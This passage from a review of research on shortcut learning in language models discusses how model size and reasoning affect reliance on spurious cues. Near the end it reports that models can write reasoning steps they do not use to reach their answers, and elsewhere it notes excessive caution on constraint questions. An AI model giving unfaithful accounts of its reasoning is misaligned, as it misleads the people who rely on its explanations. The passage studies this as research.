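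| Passage questions, "no answer" | SFT | 44.2 → 12.2 | 48.2 → 13.3 | 47.2 → 7.0 |
| Passage questions, "no answer" | KTO | 28.2 → 21.9 | 29.7 → 6.9 | 34.1 → 31.2 |
| Passage questions, "no answer" | DPO | 26.7 → 26.9 | 31.3 → 25.0 | 34.8 → 33.3 |
| Following instructions, tiny vocabulary | SFT | 39.8 → 33.8 | 36.2 → 33.4 | 39.4 → 31.4 |
| Arithmetic, answers from 1 to 5 | SFT | 48.2 → 54.6 | 51.0 → 62.6 | 62.2 → 75.8 |
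| Arithmetic, answers from 1 to 5 | KTO | 71.4 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 75.2 | 87.6 → 82.0 |

When supervised fine-tuning teaches the models to respond "no answer", the 70B model has the largest drop in accuracy of the three and ends with the lowest accuracy. With KTO on the same data, it has the smallest drop and the 8B model has by far the largest. Shuieh and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more robust overall but call the evidence inconclusive. Even this tentative suggestion may be too strong, because each result comes from a single training run and much of the larger model's advantage is better accuracy at both levels of the shortcut.

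Under supervised fine-tuning, arithmetic accuracy surprisingly rose with more affected data, possibly because of how the researchers built the data. To keep answers between 1 and 5, they added a step to the question, such as dividing the result by 20, and the worked solution remained correct. A model could therefore still learn arithmetic from these examples, and guessing a small number would not help it reproduce the solution.

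Supervised fine-tuning also trained the models harder than the two preference methods, KTO and DPO. It made three passes through the data instead of one, and its learning rate was four times that of KTO and almost seven times that of DPO. The smaller changes under preference training may partly reflect this weaker training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the method from that of the amount of training.

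### Surnames as a shortcut to facts

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on data about invented people, rather than adding a shortcut to a pretrained model through fine-tuning. This let them control everything the models learned. Each person had six attributes, such as a birth city and an employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. Otherwise the attribute was random.

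The models were trained on 50 descriptions of each of 10,000 people, then learned to answer questions about half of them and to respond "I don't know" to questions about people who had not appeared in the training text. The test covered 5,000 known people and 5,000 unknown ones. As ρ rose, the models recalled fewer facts about the known people and responded "I don't know" for fewer of the unknown ones. Models with 1 billion weights did no better in this respect than models with 100 million.

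Too little capacity can't have been the problem, because even the smallest of these models had more than 1,600 weights for each of the 60,000 facts in the training text. The result agrees with the image experiments in which large networks memorised their training examples and still followed the shortcut on new ones. The experiment can't separate the effects of depth and width, because both grew together, from 11 layers of width 704 to 32 layers of width 1,600.

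The surname shortcut probably lowered accuracy on known people by making them harder to tell apart from unknown people with the same surname. A model could then wrongly respond "I don't know" about some known people and wrongly guess about some unknown ones. Consistent with this, the models' answers about unknown people matched the surname rule more often as ρ rose. Going only by surname would not fully explain the lower accuracy, because if ρ is 0.9, a model that did so would still be right about at least 90% of the linked attributes.

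Wang and colleagues also looked for natural associations of this kind in GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller models. For each factual question, they took the Wikipedia articles that mention the subject of the question or the model's answer, and computed the share that mention both. When this share was high, the models were more confident and gave the same answer more consistently, even if it was wrong. For example, one model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery, which often appears alongside the words "computer scientist", instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which rarely does. These results are correlations, but they suggest that greater size has not removed such shortcuts from leading models.

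### Sentence structure as a shortcut to the subject

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, created fine-tuning data that linked grammar to subject matter. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 sentences, each connecting two names, such as a place and its country or a book and its author. Each type of connection had its own sequence of parts of speech. Sentences connecting a place to its country, for example, used the phrase "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". The researchers then tested the models by putting the same pairs of names into sentence patterns from other types of connection.

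| Instruction-tuned OLMo 2 | Usual pattern | Another type's pattern | Paraphrase of usual pattern | Paraphrase of another type's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 93 | 42 | 53 | 44 |
| 7B | 92 | 51 | 75 | 63 |
| 13B | 94 | 40 | 84 | 50 |

With the exact training sentences, accuracy falls by 41 to 54 points when the pattern changes, and the drop is largest in the 13B model. The versions of OLMo 2 without instruction tuning also show no trend with size. The training data contained no counterexamples, since each type of connection always had its own pattern. Tu and colleagues' explanation of robustness therefore predicts that no increase in size should help.

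On the paraphrases, the effect of size depends on whether it is measured by accuracy or by the drop. From 1B to 13B, accuracy with the unfamiliar patterns rises by 6 points, but the drop grows from 9 points to 34.

It is also unclear whether the models made a mistake. The researchers deliberately wrote neutral sentences that never name the type of connection, so after training, the pattern was the main clue to what kind of answer was expected. When Catalonia appeared in the pattern for "what kind of thing is it?", one model answered "province", which the researchers counted as wrong because they expected "Spain". As with triggers in a prompt, the model may just have learned what the pattern meant in its training examples.

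Shaib and colleagues found similar drops in published models on real tasks. On a sentiment dataset, accuracy fell from 69% to 36% for GPT-4o and from 100% to 44% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. However, these drops are weak evidence of this particular shortcut, because the researchers divided the prompt patterns by whether the model had answered correctly with the original wording. A reworded version of a successful prompt will tend to do better than a reworded version of a failed one, even in a model that has learned no link between structure and subject.

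### Everyday questions with a hidden constraint

Newer models still fail on some questions where an obvious cue conflicts with an unstated requirement. The best-known example asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more probability seven open models, with 4 to 120 billion weights, assigned to "walk" than to "drive" on questions of this kind. Six assigned more to "walk" in every phrasing of the car-wash question, and the difference did not rise or fall steadily with model size.

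Only the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving. Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. In every model, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both trips. GPT-OSS-120B was right about the car wash because it had only a weak preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so its answer does not show a benefit of size. On a wider set of 142 questions with hidden constraints, GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest accuracy of 14 models.

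As on HANS, a constant answer can look like understanding, so Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a change of a few words removes the constraint. One pair involves moving a couch, which then becomes a lamp. If p_A is how often a model respects the constraint when it applies, and p_R is how often it makes the same choice when the constraint is gone, then

selectivity = p_A − p_R.

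A model that always makes the cautious choice has a selectivity of 0, although it would score 100% on the first kind of question.

| Model | p_A | p_R | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
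| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The best models score close to the human raters, whose score is slightly inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the questions. Most of the remaining errors come from excessive caution. Questions like the car wash one, where an object has to be at the destination, are still harder. GPT-5.4 answered only 47% of these correctly when the constraint applied.

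The ranking provides little evidence about the effect of size, because most of the models come from different developers. This includes Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, which do equally well although Qwen3-32B has about a quarter of the weights. Li and colleagues also don't trace the errors to particular training data. One plausible explanation is that short distances usually go with walking in the text the models learned from, but nobody has tested this here.

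### Reasoning compared with size

Having a model reason before answering can change its reliance on a shortcut more than its size does, and researchers can test this without changing the model's weights. Reasoning first raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's accuracy on the HANS non-entailment examples from near zero to about half. In other tests, it helped much less or made the results worse.

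Grok 4.7 is the only model in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's study that reasons before answering, and the only one that keeps nearly as much accuracy on ANLI as on MNLI. It might rely less on cues in the hypothesis, but the scoring could also explain the result. Grok returns no answer scores, so the researchers could not correct for a favourite answer, and without this correction DeepSeek-V4-Pro's R on MNLI would also have been much lower. Mistral Large 3, scored the same way as Grok, also has a fairly small difference, at 36% and 23%. Grok was tested on only 400 examples per task, and on the newly written pairs it showed the usual pattern, with 50% in MNLI's style and 42% without cues. It does keep more accuracy on ANLI than any other model, perhaps because reasoning helps it work out the missing nouns.

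In the study of hidden constraints, telling models to think step by step changed selectivity by about 0.01 or less in each of four models. Li and colleagues left the models' reasoning at its default settings, so some may already have been reasoning without the instruction. The result therefore doesn't show how the same models would do with no reasoning at all.

For models that take images, *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) compares versions trained to reason at length with ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same size. The shortcut is to reuse earlier written reasoning instead of looking at the image again. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL with 32 billion weights used the image in 31.8% of cases, compared with 60.0% for the ordinary version of the same size and 22.6% for the reasoning version with 8 billion weights. The larger reasoning model therefore scored 9 points higher than the smaller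 one, but 28 points lower than the ordinary model of its own size. Blocking access to the earlier text raised the larger reasoning model's score by 22 points, so that text caused much of the problem. The reasoning and ordinary versions also had different post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

A model may write out reasoning steps without using them to reach its answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) reports that, throughout training on arithmetic with remainders, models skipped steps more often when a problem contained certain numbers that made its solution easier to predict. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports similar behaviour in large language models. Performance on questions that should need several steps fell by nearly a factor of three when researchers removed direct associations between question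 and answer.

Longer reasoning can lead a model to a shortcut it would otherwise have avoided. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* includes trivial questions that resemble famous puzzles, such as one that mentions the chance of a shared birthday in a room of people and then asks how many rooms there are. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, because they recognised the puzzle and tried to apply its complicated solution. Adding irrelevant sentences tended to raise accuracy, most clearly in OpenAI's o3, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognise. The shortcut must come from training, since nothing in the prompt links the wording to a difficult solution.

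The same paper tested models on predicting students' grades from their habits. Hours of study correlated with the true grades at 0.73, far more strongly than sleep or stress did. With no examples in the prompt, longer reasoning led Claude Opus 4 to give less weight to study hours and more to the weaker features, and its errors grew. Results for other models varied, and Qwen3-32B improved with longer reasoning. When the prompt contained 16 students with their actual grades, Claude Opus 4's predictions closely followed study hours however long it reasoned.
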